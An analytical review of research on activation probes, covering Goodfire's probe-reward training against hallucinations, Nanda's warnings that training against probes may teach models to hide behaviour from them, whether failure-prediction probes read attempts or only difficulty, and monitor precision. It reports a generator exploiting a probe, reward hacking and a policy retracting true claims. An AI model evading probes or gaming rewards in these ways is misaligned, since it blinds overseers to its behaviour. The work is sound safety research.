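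Nanda expects these methods to work best when a model could do well in several ways and the method steers it towards one of them. Uses include preventing reward hacking and emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave in unrelated settings. He says his own work on a related method, CAFT, found that the approach "seems to somewhat work". Goodfire calls the principle "not fighting backprop", after backpropagation, the calculation that determines how training changes each weight. The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Goodfire's Thomas McGrath and Dan Balsam is titled *Don't Fight Backprop* after the same idea.

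### Nanda's cautions

Nanda does not know whether using internals to train the most advanced models would do more good than harm, and he thinks the purpose matters. He has few worries about using a probe to discourage cluttered code or help a model adapt to a user's language and culture, because he expects such uses to do less damage to safety audits. He worries more about using one to prevent reward hacking, because that might damage developers' ability to detect deception in general. But reward hacking is also one of the problems on which he expects the methods to work best, which is awkward for his case.

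He is most wary of periodically retraining the probe during the run, for instance every 100 steps, though he admits that this would probably make the method more effective. A model can avoid a fixed probe's penalty by representing the behaviour in a different form, which a new probe fitted after training could probably still detect. But if the probe is repeatedly refitted, the model can keep avoiding the penalty only by representing the behaviour in a form that such probes can't detect.

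A commenter objected that Nanda had given no clear argument for treating the two cases differently. Training against a probe can have three outcomes. The model may behave as intended without changing its representations, change them in a way that a new probe can still read, or change them so that new probes fail. Nanda is willing to risk the third outcome once. The commenter argued that if the first shift left the information readable, the next probably will too, so the risk is about the same as before.

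Nanda replied that repeating the process "will eventually break your ability to probe", because it puts much more pressure on whether the model can be probed at all. He and the commenter could both be right if each round carries a small risk that accumulates over many rounds. Suppose each retraining had a 2% chance of leaving the model with representations that no new probe could read. After 50 retrainings, the chance that this had happened would be about 64%. Neither gave a measured risk per round.

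### How Goodfire trained a model with probe rewards

Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* applies the idea to hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. Its method is called Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards (RLFR). Goodfire chose hallucinations because checking facts is slow and expensive, so a developer can't easily reward accuracy directly. The team trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, on about 20,000 questions from LongFact++, a dataset that asks for long, detailed answers on subjects such as history, medicine and law.

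The method works only if the activations contain information about accuracy that the model does not use when it writes. Goodfire's web summary of *Features as Rewards* suggests several possible reasons for this. The model may be uncertain whether the task calls for facts, since people also ask it for fiction. Earlier training may have rewarded fluent, confident answers. The parts of the network that check facts may have too little influence on the parts that write the text.

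To label their data, the team had the untrained model write several answers to each question. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted about 5 million factual claims from these answers and checked each one twice with web search. It found 65% of them supported and 23% unsupported, and could not settle the rest. The team then asked Gemma to maintain, retract or correct each unsupported claim, and Gemini graded the results. Gemma maintained 39% of the false claims. Only 15% of its attempted corrections succeeded, compared with 69% of its retractions.

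These labels trained four probes, all on activations from the original model.

| Probe | What it estimates | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Localization | Whether a token belongs to the same claim as the token before it | 0.88 |
| Classification | Whether the claim is false | 0.94 |
| Retraction | Whether the model properly withdrew a false claim | 0.88 |
| Correction | Whether the model replaced a false claim with a true one | 0.88 |

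At each training step, the policy writes answers to a batch of questions. A frozen copy of the original model reads them, and the first two probes find claims that are probably false. A claim is flagged if the classification probe scores it at 0.7 or higher. In a separate prompt, the policy then makes 32 attempts to deal with each flagged claim. The retraction or correction probe scores each attempt, and training reinforces the attempts that score best within their group. The full run had 360 steps, with 32,768 attempts per batch.

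In one published example, the trained model wrote that Babe Ruth had won the World Series 12 times, then corrected the number to seven. In another, it wrote that regulators had blocked Siemens from buying an Alstom business in 2005, then said it was not aware of such a case that year. Gemini accepted this as a correct retraction because the real decision came in 2019.

### The safeguards

The reward probes read only the frozen copy's activations, but the policy can still write text that the probes misjudge. The other safeguards are meant to make such text harder to find or to reduce the reward it gets.

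A large reward model trained on limited data can fit many different rules that agree on its training examples but disagree elsewhere, and a policy can exploit the disagreements. *Features as Rewards* argues that a small probe allows fewer such rules. It describes its probes as having "extremely low-expressivity", which is true only by comparison with a full language model. Three of its four probes are attention probes with up to 32 heads, and the fourth, the localization probe, is a small four-layer transformer. All are more flexible than the linear probes used in many monitoring studies.

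The team also had the frozen Gemma copy grade the quality of each attempt's text, and counted the probe's score only if the attempt passed. Illegible or badly formatted attempts earned −0.2. Attempts earned nothing if they were too vague, mentioned the grading exercise, or did something other than the action the model had announced. For the remaining attempts, the team limited the probe's score to between 0.1 and 0.95, so the policy gained nothing by pushing the score above 0.95.

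Because retracting is easier than correcting, the team made it pay less:

retraction reward = 0.65 × (p − λ)

Here p is the retraction probe's score, and the same limits of 0.1 and 0.95 apply to p − λ. The number λ starts at zero and rises whenever retractions make up more than 40% of the acceptable attempts. If λ is 0.2, a retraction that scores 0.9 receives a reward of 0.46, while a correction that scores only 0.6 receives 0.60.

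This adjustment seems to have mattered in training. Of the false claims the probes caught, the model retracted 50% and corrected fewer than 3% after 60 steps. By step 360, it retracted 36% and corrected 17%. The combined share stayed about the same, so the later training mainly turned retractions into corrections. The early result fits Nanda's argument about the easiest route, because admitting ignorance is simple, honest and possible for almost any claim.

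The reward had a flaw that these safeguards did not cover. When the probes flagged a true claim by mistake, the untrained model stood by it 37% of the time, but the trained model almost never did. Standing by a claim earned no reward, even if the claim was true, and the team had trained both reward probes only on attempts to deal with false claims. The policy therefore learned to back down from any claim the probes flagged. It could do this without fooling either probe, so a frozen copy does not protect against a reward that omits part of what the developer wants.

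### What the 58% reduction includes

RLFR reduced hallucinations by 58% on 999 test questions about biography, medicine, law and citations. Most of that reduction requires the probes to keep running while the model answers users. The probes flag a claim, the model retracts or corrects it, and the system inserts that text into the answer before the model continues. To reach the 58% figure, the model also wrote 32 possible retractions or corrections for each flagged claim, and the reward probes helped choose which one to insert.

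The table divides the reduction into three parts, in percentage points. The first comes from the trained model making fewer false claims unprompted. The second comes from the model making fewer false claims after the system inserts a retraction or correction. The third is the effect of dealing with individual claims, minus the harm done to true ones.

| System | Fewer false claims unprompted | Effect on later text | Claims dealt with | Total |
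|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model with probes | 0 | 25.9 | 5.0 | 30.9 |
| Trained model without probes | 10.0 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Trained model with probes, nothing inserted | 10.0 | 0 | 21.3 | 31.4 |
| Trained model with probes, text inserted | 10.0 | 34.7 | 11.8 | 56.6 |
| The same, choosing from 32 attempts | 10.0 | 35.4 | 12.5 | 58.0 |

The untrained model made about 64 checkable claims per answer, of which 17.5 were false. With the full system, the trained model wrote 9.6 false claims per answer. The probes caught 5.4 of these, and the model corrected 1.2 and retracted 1.9, leaving 6.5. It also wrongly withdrew or changed 0.9 true claims. Counting those as errors brings the total to 7.4, which is 58% below 17.5.

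A developer who released the trained model without the probes would get only the 10% reduction, from 17.5 false claims per answer to 15.8. Even this is notable, because the reward applied to the retractions and corrections and not to the original answers. Using the probes with the untrained model reduces hallucinations by three times as much. Training cuts the remaining errors by a further 37% when the trained and untrained models both have the probes and one attempt per claim, which is the best measure of what training adds.

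The team also tested whether Gemma could grade its own attempts in words, without a probe. The next table covers false claims that the probes had caught. It shows results averaged over three runs, with the attempts left out of the answer.

| Model | Attempts per claim | Method of choosing | Corrected | Retracted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1 | None | 4.2% | 12.9% | 17.1% |
| Untrained | 32 | Gemma's written grades | 5.9% | 15.9% | 21.8% |
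| Untrained | 32 | Reward probes | 11.4% | 19.3% | 30.7% |
| Trained | 1 | None | 16.5% | 35.7% | 52.2% |
| Trained | 32 | Reward probes | 22.9% | 32.4% | 55.3% |

The probes chose better attempts than Gemma's written grades did, which supports the claim that the activations contain information missing from the model's written output. Training had a larger effect than choosing among 32 attempts, and it reduces the compute needed to produce each answer.

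The comparisons with other training methods are weaker. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's written grades made the model hallucinate more, but the team did not repeat that experiment with the final method because of the expense. Ordinary fine-tuning on the correction data raised the share of fixed claims by only two to four percentage points, and the team abandoned it early.

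Gemini, with web search, graded all these outcomes. Because Gemini was not part of the reward, its grades could show whether the policy had improved or had only raised its probe scores, which is an advantage over experiments on deception. However, Gemini had also labelled the probes' training data using the same prompts, so the policy may have learned some of Gemini's mistakes. The team checked more than 500 examples by hand for such errors.

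Tests showed few side effects on ordinary answers. The trained model made about as many claims as before, so it had not reduced its errors by making fewer claims. Gemini preferred its answers to the original model's in 50.9% of 999 comparisons. Most benchmark scores barely changed, though accuracy on MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%.

Inserting text into the answers caused a more visible problem. About 3% of the answers went off course after a bad intervention. In one, the model discussed a real Supreme Court case, wrongly said it did not know of any such case, and then kept retracting whatever it wrote about the case.

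### What the method costs

*Features as Rewards* reports that probe rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,818 in computing time. It estimates that Gemini would have cost at least $344,064, or about 90 times as much, counting only its charge for web searches. Goodfire's web summary of the paper puts the whole 360-step run at roughly $2,500, which is inconsistent with the paper's higher figure for rewards alone.

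The comparison leaves out the cost of the labels. Checking 5 million claims twice, in batches of ten, takes about 1 million requests to Gemini, and grading the retractions and corrections takes another 660,000. At the price the team used for its estimate, all these requests would cost about $58,000 if each incurred one search charge. With that cost included, the probes would be five to six times cheaper than Gemini for a first run. The advantage grows if a developer reuses the labels.

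### Whether the probes still worked afterwards

Critics worry most that the probe will stop working as a monitor, so the team tested all four probes on the trained model's own activations. The localization and classification probes together caught 61% of the false claims in its ordinary answers, and 88% of their flags were correct. Before training, they had caught 62%, with about 90% of flags correct. Their performance declined only slightly, but neither probe's score was part of the reward; the probes only selected which claims the policy had to reconsider.

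The retraction and correction probes provide a more relevant test because the policy trained on their scores. The team used them to choose among 32 attempts by the trained model. The chosen attempts succeeded 55.5% of the time when the probes were applied to the frozen copy's activations and 55.3% when they were applied to the trained model's own. But a single attempt chosen without any probe succeeded 52.2% of the time. Even if a probe had stopped working completely, the success rate might have fallen by only about three points, so the test could easily miss partial damage. Comparing each probe's AUROC on attempts written before and after training would be more sensitive.

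The paper claims that learning the intended behaviour was easier than evading the probe in this case, and that this could plausibly change with more training. Goodfire's web summary claims more broadly that "changing behaviour turns out to be far easier than changing representations". The experiment does not support the broader claim, because the reward came from a frozen copy and so training did not test which of the two is easier to change.

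### Evidence from one company

Seven Goodfire employees wrote the paper, and the company has a commercial interest in the result. In July 2026, Goodfire reported reproducing RLFR on its own platform, Silico. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* describes the platform as a former internal tool that now costs enterprise customers $1,000 per seat a month. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* advertises an agent on the platform that plans and runs experiments.

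A second run makes it less likely that the original result was due to chance, but it is not independent evidence, because the same company developed the method, ran the reproduction and used it to promote a product. A team with no stake in Silico could provide a stronger test by grading the answers with a different model or with human experts.

A mostly outside team adapted PROPEL from the same method, so it comes closer to independent evidence, and its generator did exploit the probe. This is compatible with RLFR's result, because RLFR's policy had to handle a different claim each time and had an easy honest option, while PROPEL's generator could choose its own subject and repeat whatever scored well.

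### When proponents accept the practice

Proponents defend only some uses of probes in training. *Features as Rewards* supports using probes as rewards if they are well calibrated. It relies on a frozen copy of the model and on separate checks that the policy writes natural text. It also suggests sending cases to a more expensive grader when the probe's confidence is low. McGrath sets a stricter condition for risky training runs, requiring a strong separation between training and testing.

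Nanda's conditions are that the model should have an acceptable way to do well on the task that is easier to learn than evading the probe, and that the developer should not keep retraining the probe during the run. He is more comfortable with uses that only improve a model's skills or style. Even then, *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends research on the practice, not its immediate use in the most advanced models.

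RLFR meets most of these conditions because it deals with factual claims, most of which a web search can settle. Goodfire could therefore check the probes' calibration and measure the results without relying on the probes. To reward a model for acting for the right reasons, one of Nanda's examples, a developer would first need a reliable way to label the model's reasons.

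## Whether probes read the attempt or only the difficulty of the problem

A probe that predicts success may be detecting how the current attempt is going, or only how hard the problem is for the model. Either signal can produce the same high AUROC. A developer can choose training problems using difficulty alone, but needs information about the current attempt to decide whether to stop it.

### How one AUROC mixes two comparisons

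When a test covers many problems, some of the success-failure pairs behind an AUROC consist of two attempts at the same problem, and the rest compare attempts at different problems. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the measure accordingly:

pooled AUROC = λ × within-problem AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-problem AUROC

Here λ is the share of pairs that come from the same problem. The formula holds because the pooled AUROC is the fraction of all pairs that the probe ranks correctly, counting ties as half, and each pair comes from either the same problem or two different problems.

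A problem with S successes and F failures supplies S × F same-problem pairs. Adding these up over all problems and dividing by the total number of pairs gives λ:

λ = Σ(S × F) / (ΣS × ΣF)

If the model attempts each problem only once, every problem has either no successes or no failures, so every product S × F is zero and λ = 0. The pooled AUROC then depends only on comparisons between different problems, and even a high value cannot show that the probe detects anything about the attempt.

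A probe that reads only difficulty gives the same score to every attempt at a problem, so all same-problem pairs are ties and the within-problem AUROC is exactly 0.50. If λ is 0.05 and the between-problem AUROC is 0.87, the pooled AUROC is 0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.87, or about 0.85. The probe looks good even though its score contains no information about the attempt. Conversely, a probe that ranked attempts at the same problem perfectly but ranked attempts at different problems at chance would look almost useless, with a pooled AUROC of 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.50, or about 0.53.

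*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example from real data. A coding agent made ten attempts at each of two programming tasks, and solved one task nine times and the other once. The ten successes and ten failures form 100 pairs of a success and a failure. A predictor that scores each attempt only by its task's success rate ties on the 18 pairs from the same task and ranks 81 of the other 82 correctly. With ties counted as half, its pooled AUROC is 0.90.

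Making more attempts at each problem does not solve this. If every problem gets the same number of attempts, λ is largest when all the problems have the same solve rate, and it then equals one divided by the number of problems. With 100 problems, same-problem pairs therefore make up at most 1% of the total. Repeated attempts do make it possible to calculate the within-problem AUROC separately.

### A prediction after four tokens

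In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) reported that a linear probe could predict whether a model would solve a mathematics problem from the first four tokens of its reasoning. David recorded one Qwen3-8B answer to each of 750 easy and 750 hard problems from the MATH benchmark. At token 4, the probe had an AUROC of 0.84 and an accuracy of 76%. A baseline that combined the model's next-token entropy with the length of the text had an AUROC of only 0.59 at token 8.

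David concluded that reasoning models assess their own chances of success within a few tokens, and that Qwen3-8B often recognises a failing path but cannot correct it. The study design cannot support this conclusion because it has only one attempt per problem, which makes λ zero.

Difficulty alone could explain the probe's accuracy in David's results. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. A rule that predicted success on every easy problem and failure on every hard one would be right about 76.5% of the time, which matches the probe's accuracy. The probe's AUROC was higher than the 0.77 the rule would get, so the probe detected more than whether a problem was easy or hard, but the improvement could come from finer differences in difficulty.

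David also tested easy and hard problems separately and found AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.72 at token 4. This is a partial control, because each group still contains hundreds of different problems at two levels of difficulty. The answers also had a limit of 512 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model, so some labels may record whether a solution fitted within the limit, and that too depends heavily on the problem.

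### The same test with 256 attempts per problem

To compare attempts at the same problem, Bulut used a public collection of attempts by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, at 128 MATH problems, with 256 attempts per problem. Bulut ran the recorded text through a compressed copy of the model to recompute the activations, then trained a probe of David's design.

The table compares the pooled AUROC with the within-problem AUROC. The pooled column uses eight attempts at each of the 128 problems, so λ is below 0.01. The within-problem column uses all 256 attempts at the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures to compare.

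| Tokens of reasoning | Pooled AUROC | Within-problem AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| 8 | 0.678 | 0.481 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 |

At token 4, the pooled result matches David's, but the within-problem result is no better than guessing (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527). The 22 problems contained 94% of all failures in the collection, so a probe could predict most failures just by recognising those problems.

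The result at token 4 is unsurprising in part because two attempts at a problem that open with the same four tokens have identical activations at that point, so no probe could give them different scores. The results at later tokens, where the texts are more likely to differ, are better evidence that early activations contain little information about the attempt.

The reconstruction does not match David's results beyond the first few tokens. David's probe kept an AUROC of around 0.8 past token 100, while Bulut's fell below 0.6 by token 16. Bulut attributes the fall to information from the prompt that is still present in the activations at token 4 but fades as the model writes more. This does not explain why David's signal lasted. David's problems came from two groups chosen for their contrast in difficulty, which may have kept difficulty easier to detect, but confirming that would require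 repeated attempts by David's own model.

If difficulty reduces the loss most, a probe trained on many problems at once may learn difficulty and miss a weaker signal about the attempt. Bulut therefore subtracted each problem's average activation, which removes what its attempts have in common, and trained a new probe on the remainder. The new probe's within-problem AUROC was 0.490 at token 4, rose to 0.556 at token 32, and stayed between 0.52 and 0.54 after that.

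Bulut also trained a separate probe for each of the 22 problems. For three problems, the probes had a strong signal at token 4, with AUROCs of 0.92, 0.84 and 0.78. In two of the three, failed attempts were four to six times shorter than successful ones, because the model sometimes answered with almost no reasoning. Information about the attempt can therefore be present from the first tokens, but these three problems accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures. Bulut ran both checks after seeing the main results, so they are more exploratory than the rest.

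The outcome of an attempt may be only partly decided when a probe reads the activations. In another experiment, Bulut cut off attempts partway through and had the model continue from the same point several times. At 148 of the cut-off points, some but not all of four continuations succeeded. After four more continuations from each, 55 of these points still had three to five successes out of eight. The written reasoning at those points was compatible with either outcome, so even an ideal probe could not have reliably predicted the result of a single continuation. The continuations were limited to 1,024 reasoning tokens, and longer ones might have succeeded more consistently.

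### How far difficulty alone can go

Bulut next measured how well difficulty could predict success without any access to the reasoning. Using 192,315 solutions by the full DeepSeek-R1 model to 91,573 problems, Bulut predicted whether each solution was correct from the share of the model's other solutions to the same problem that were correct. Most problems had only one other solution, but this method still had an AUROC of 0.873, within the 0.79 to 0.95 range of published probes on reasoning models. It reached 0.917 on graduate-level science questions, with 256 attempts at each by Llama-3.3-70B.

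This estimate uses the results of other attempts, which are not available to a probe on a new problem. It shows that an AUROC in the published range is possible without any information about the attempt being scored. Finding out whether a particular probe gets its score this way requires testing that probe.

In another test, Bulut fixed the method and success criterion in advance. The test used 89 MATH problems and two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B. A baseline predictor used only the problem's difficulty level, its topic, simple statistics of its text, and the model's name. A second predictor added fifteen measurements from the first 512 tokens of reasoning, such as entropy and the size of the changes between successive activations.

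On 17 held-out problems, the AUROC rose from 0.828 to 0.853. The 95% interval for the improvement ran from −0.054 to +0.167, so the test failed its criterion of an interval above zero. But that interval includes improvements large enough to make the predictor almost perfect, so the result is only weak evidence that the measurements were useless. For one of the two models, the baseline already ranked every held-out attempt correctly, so the measurements could not improve it. For the other, they raised the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.76, but on only 17 attempts. The fifteen measurements are summaries that Bulut chose by hand, and a probe trained on the full activations might capture more.

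Bulut's work is also limited because it has a single author and covers only activations from small models on mathematics problems. It mostly examines the first 512 tokens of attempts that can run to many thousands. It reports no findings about probes that read activations at an intermediate answer, when the model has done a good deal of work that could be right or wrong.

### Agents that work over many turns

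The study by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues covers longer attempts and larger models. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many turns, running commands and reading the results. Researchers have built monitors that predict during a run whether the agent will fail, often with AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.94.

The team calculated λ for several collections of agent runs. Pairs in which the same model attempted the same task made up less than 0.07% of the total. On one collection of 80,036 coding runs, a predictor that used only how often each model failed each task had a pooled AUROC of 0.945 and a within-task AUROC of 0.500.

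They then trained linear probes on the activations of two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which had each attempted 500 software-repair tasks ten times. They read the activations at several layers after one, three, five and ten turns. The average within-task AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. The best result that survived a correction for multiple testing was 0.551. When the team added a feature that encoded the outcome, the same procedure scored 1.000, so a fault in the procedure probably doesn't explain the weak results. The Laguna data rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or more, but they don't rule out a small real signal.

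Predictors based on the agent's visible behaviour, such as errors and repeated actions, picked up more signal about the run as it went on. On 63,657 runs that all lasted at least ten turns, their within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. But for Qwen3-Coder-480B, a much larger model, it stayed at about 0.50 through twenty turns.

Failures were also easier to predict for weaker agents. Among 17 models in one collection, the within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. The figures for individual models are imprecise because the whole collection contained only about 1,000 same-task pairs. But if the pattern holds, early monitoring will work worst on the most capable agents.

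Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also tested whether weak information about a run is useful in practice. They replayed recorded runs on 250 tasks under fixed token budgets. One policy chose which tasks to attempt, using another model's success rates to estimate difficulty. Another attempted the tasks in order and stopped any run that a behavioural monitor flagged after five turns. The stopping policy solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than the choosing policy. Adding the monitor to the choosing policy reduced the number of solved tasks by 0.6 to 4.2, which was within the margin of error.

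In simulations with monitors of different quality, stopping runs helped only once the within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or about 0.93 with 5 million. The real monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55 early in a run. The thresholds depend on the tasks and the budget, and the choosing policy had the advantage of knowing each task's average token use from the recorded runs. Even so, the gap is too large for a modest improvement in probes to close.

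### Length and uncertainty as cheaper explanations

A probe may also be reading the length of the run so far, rather than difficulty or progress. In the agent study, the activations encoded length almost perfectly. A baseline using only three measures of length had a higher pooled AUROC than the best activation probe at every point tested, by 0.03 to 0.09. Long runs tend to belong to hard tasks, and the baseline's within-task AUROC was about 0.50, which is chance level.

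A test can also leak a run's length through the choice of where in the run to apply the monitor. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt a published monitor and applied it a quarter of the way through each run, where its AUROC was 0.630. When they applied it after a fixed number of turns, at a similar average depth, its AUROC fell to 0.566. Finding the quarter point requires knowing when the run will end, so the first test gave the monitor information it would not have during a live run.

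Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard faced a similar problem in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), where they trained linear probes to tell which tenth of a chain of thought a token came from. The best probes for their three models were right 30% to 36% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 13% to 25% on chains longer than those in training. They caution that the probes may partly read a token's position and the expected length of the text rather than the model's progress towards a solution.

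Uncertainty in the model's output is another signal that takes little compute. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) compared a probe with a classifier that used only the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. They trained both on the same labels, which makes the comparison stricter than David's.

They predicted whether irrelevant details would change the model's confidence. They wrote physics problems in sets of four that differed in one detail, such as the floor area of a laboratory in a question about kinetic energy, and used a symbolic solver to confirm that the detail could not affect the answer. They labelled a set "sensitive" if changing the detail cut the model's probability for the correct answer by a factor of at least 1.65.

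On 135 sets, the probe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.760 and the entropy classifier 0.727. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.074 to +0.141, so it is unclear which is better. At a false positive rate of 10%, the entropy classifier identified 36% of the sensitive sets and the probe 29%. The probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than that of a classifier that used the words of the problem, so a comparison with only this weaker baseline would have made the activations look more valuable.

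Difficulty partly explains this result. A probe trained to predict whether the model would answer correctly reached an AUROC of 0.766 on the sensitivity labels, slightly above the sensitivity probe itself. When Mishra and colleagues removed the part of the sensitivity probe's score that correctness could explain, its AUROC fell only to 0.738. Sensitivity therefore overlaps with difficulty but does not seem to be the same property.

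### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

Even if a probe detects the state of an attempt, it could be reading a by-product that doesn't affect the answer. Researchers test this by steering, which means changing the model's activations along a chosen direction while it runs and checking whether its behaviour changes. If a direction for "this reasoning is correct" helps the model reason, pushing the activations along it should produce more correct answers.

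In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) ran this test on a 3-million-parameter model they trained from scratch on a number puzzle. The model combines six given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, and can write a "back" step to undo a move. After every move, a program can check whether the target is still reachable, so each step of an attempt has an exact label, which can change several times within one problem.

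Early in an attempt, linear probes predicted better than chance whether the final answer would be correct, and by the end their AUROC was about 0.94. The problem does not change during an attempt, so a fixed estimate of its difficulty would not by itself explain this improvement. But by the end the model has written out its whole search, so the probe may only be detecting whether the text has reached the target.

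The team built steering directions from the probe's weights, from the difference between the average activations of correct and incorrect cases, and by optimising a vector directly to make correct answers more likely. They tried these at different layers, components, positions and strengths, and none improved the model's reasoning consistently. In one set of tests on 256 problems, the optimised vector at best corrected five answers and spoiled three, while the difference of averages at best corrected five and spoiled four. Steering at more points changed more answers, mostly for the worse. With so few changes in either direction, the tests could have missed a small benefit.

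Steering along a linear probe's weights can fail even if the model uses the information, because the weights are chosen to separate two classes and need not point in the direction in which the classes differ. Suppose one number in the activation is the signal plus some noise, and another is the noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first to cancel the noise. Steering along its weights would change both numbers, although only the first contains the signal. Nwadike and colleagues partly covered this possibility by trying the other two kinds of direction.

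Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, had much more success with a separate direction for each question. They tested two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on 25 reasoning tasks. For each question, they copied activations from the model's chain of thought, one at a time, into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled an activation "recovering" if the copy led to the correct answer and "failed" otherwise. The question's direction was the average of its recovering activations minus half the average of its failed ones.

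Before the model began its immediate answer, the two researchers turned its last activation to point in this direction. The table gives the average accuracy over the 25 tasks.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 46% | 52% |
| Full chain of thought | 69% | 77% |
| Immediate answer, direction for that question | 85% | 86% |
| Immediate answer, direction averaged over the task | 46% | 50% |

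These gains depend on knowing the correct answer, which was used to label each activation, so the procedure selects activations already known to produce that answer. On simple questions, the direction may contain little more than the answer. On arithmetic tasks, the steered model wrote out short intermediate steps, which suggests that the direction can also start a useful calculation. When Mehrafarin and Konstas trained a model to predict the direction from the question alone, accuracy stayed at the level reached by answering immediately without steering.

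The two studies are consistent. Activations can contain information that causes a correct answer to a particular question, but neither study found a single direction that makes a model reason correctly in general. A linear probe trained on many problems uses the same weights for all of them, so it is closer to the averaged direction, which had no benefit.

Steering along a probe's direction sometimes works in part. Mishra and colleagues added their probe's direction to the activations for problems on which the model had been stable, and the model's sensitivity to the irrelevant detail rose steadily. But even at twice the probe's normal scale, only 37% of those problems crossed the threshold for "sensitive".

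A monitor can raise an alarm by detecting a by-product that reliably accompanies failure, even if it doesn't detect the cause. The difference between cause and by-product matters more when developers use the monitor's score in training, because training might change the by-product without changing the model's behaviour.

### What a difficulty probe is good for

Whether it matters that a probe reads only difficulty depends on what its score has to compare.

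| Use of the score | What it compares | Is difficulty enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose training problems | Different problems | Yes, if it is difficulty for this model |
| Send hard questions to a stronger model | Different questions | Yes |
| Stop a failing attempt | Attempts at one problem | No |
| Pick the best of several answers | Attempts at one problem | No |
| Reward rollouts under GRPO | Attempts at one problem | No |

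A monitor that reads only difficulty would flag every attempt at a hard problem, including the successful ones. Its score would have no effect as a reward under GRPO, because GRPO compares each rollout only with others on the same problem.

A curriculum probe can be useful even if it reads only the difficulty of a problem. PROPEL's probes score a task before any solver has attempted it, so they have no attempt to read. However, a high pooled AUROC does not show that a probe can choose training problems. The probe may only be separating problems that the model always solves from problems that it never solves, and neither kind gives GRPO a training signal. Researchers should test whether the probe can identify problems that the model solves only some of the time.

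Some probes distinguish between attempts at the same task. In *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's reward probes picked out better attempts from 32 that tried to fix the same false claim. A probe that read only how hard the claim was to fix would have scored all 32 equally. However, Goodfire's probes read finished attempts, which is easier than predicting the outcome from the opening tokens.

### What would settle the question

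The most direct evidence would come from many attempts at each problem, with the within-problem AUROC reported next to the pooled one. The sample need not be very large. In the agent study, 142 tasks with ten attempts each, including both successes and failures on each task, gave a standard error of 0.019, small enough to detect a within-task AUROC of about 0.55. Public collections of repeated attempts can reduce the need to generate new ones, as in Bulut's reconstruction, which required no new solutions.

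When repeated attempts are unavailable, researchers can check whether a probe adds anything to a predictor that has seen only the question. Bulut's baseline used simple statistics of the text. A stronger baseline would be a probe on the activations at the end of the prompt, like those of Lugoloobi and colleagues, because it would capture difficulty for that particular model. Researchers should score both predictors on the same problems, and use enough of them to get a narrower interval than Bulut's.

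These checks matter most late in an attempt or at an intermediate answer, where developers would use a probe. Bulut predicts that the checks would substantially weaken the results of Zhang and colleagues, whose data already include both correct and incorrect intermediate answers from the same chain of thought. The checks also need to be run on larger models. Bulut's evidence about DeepSeek-R1 comes from its answers, not its activations, and the largest model in the agent study's probe tests had 35 billion parameters.

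## What a probe must detect reliably before it can serve as a monitor

A probe that reads the attempt itself, and not just the difficulty of the problem, can still be useless as an alarm if the behaviour it looks for is rare. Suppose a model gives 1 million responses, of which 1 in 10,000 is bad, and the probe has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%. The probe catches 80 of the 100 bad responses, but it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 80 of its 10,079 alarms are real, which is a precision of 0.8%. In general:

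precision = πr / [πr + (1 − π)f]

As before, r is the probe's recall and f is its false positive rate, but π is now the share of responses that are bad. Raising recall to 100% would increase precision to only 1%. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.008%, less than a hundredth of its original value.

Few test sets are large enough to measure such a low false-alarm rate. The largest in the study of high-stakes conversations by McKenzie and colleagues has 2,984 conversations, half of them low-stakes, so a single false alarm raises the measured rate by about 0.07 percentage points.

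### Adding a slower check

Low precision matters less if an alarm only triggers a second check, such as a language model that reads the whole response. Suppose this check recognises 90% of the bad responses it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The table covers the same million responses. Its last row shows the results with a lower probe threshold, assuming this raises the probe's recall to 95% and its false positive rate to 10%.

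| Design | Responses sent to second check | Bad responses caught, of 100 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 0 | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| Probe, then second check | 10,079 | 72 | 100 | 42% |
| Probe with lower threshold, then second check | 100,085 | 86 | 1,000 | 8% |

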